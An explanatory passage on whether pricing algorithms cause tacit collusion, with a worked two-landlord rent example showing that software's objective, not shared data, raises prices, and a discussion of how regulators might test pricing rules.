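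Tacit collusion is not generally illegal. Clark and Ershov explain that most competition laws target agreements or communication between firms, so a company that independently adopts pricing software usually breaks no law even if prices rise. Australia also lets its regulator pursue some price-fixing understandings that firms reach without explicit communication.

### Is shared data the source of the harm?

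The economist Joseph Harrington argues that it is not, and that restricting it could backfire. The alternative is to focus on how the software uses the data. Suppose that two landlords have no running costs, and each can fill this many apartments:

3,000 − 2 × own rent + rival's rent

A program given this formula and both rents will settle on a rent of $1,000 if it maximises each landlord's own profit, and will recommend $1,500 if it maximises their combined profit. The data are the same in both cases, so the extra $500 comes entirely from the program's goal. A ban on sharing data might leave that goal in place while making the software worse at predicting demand.

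Wang and Ye think their simulations are consistent with Harrington's concern, since withholding demand data sometimes raised the profits of patient agents. But the argument is much less convincing for data on rivals' prices. Danish concrete sellers and Alberta's generators had no shared program to recommend prices, and publishing prices or bids still seems to have helped them charge more.

Clark and Ershov report that Harrington and others have suggested regulating the pricing rules in algorithms instead of looking only for communication between firms. Regulators could ban rules that make collusion more likely, or test software in simulated markets to see whether it punishes price cuts. Such tests would miss high prices that don't depend on punishment. Regulators would also have to test programs both separately and together, because Werner's algorithms behaved differently depending on their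 competitors.

The film exchange could first check whether its three smaller sellers get their software from the same supplier. If they do, hiding the large seller's price might achieve little, because the supplier could still coordinate the three.
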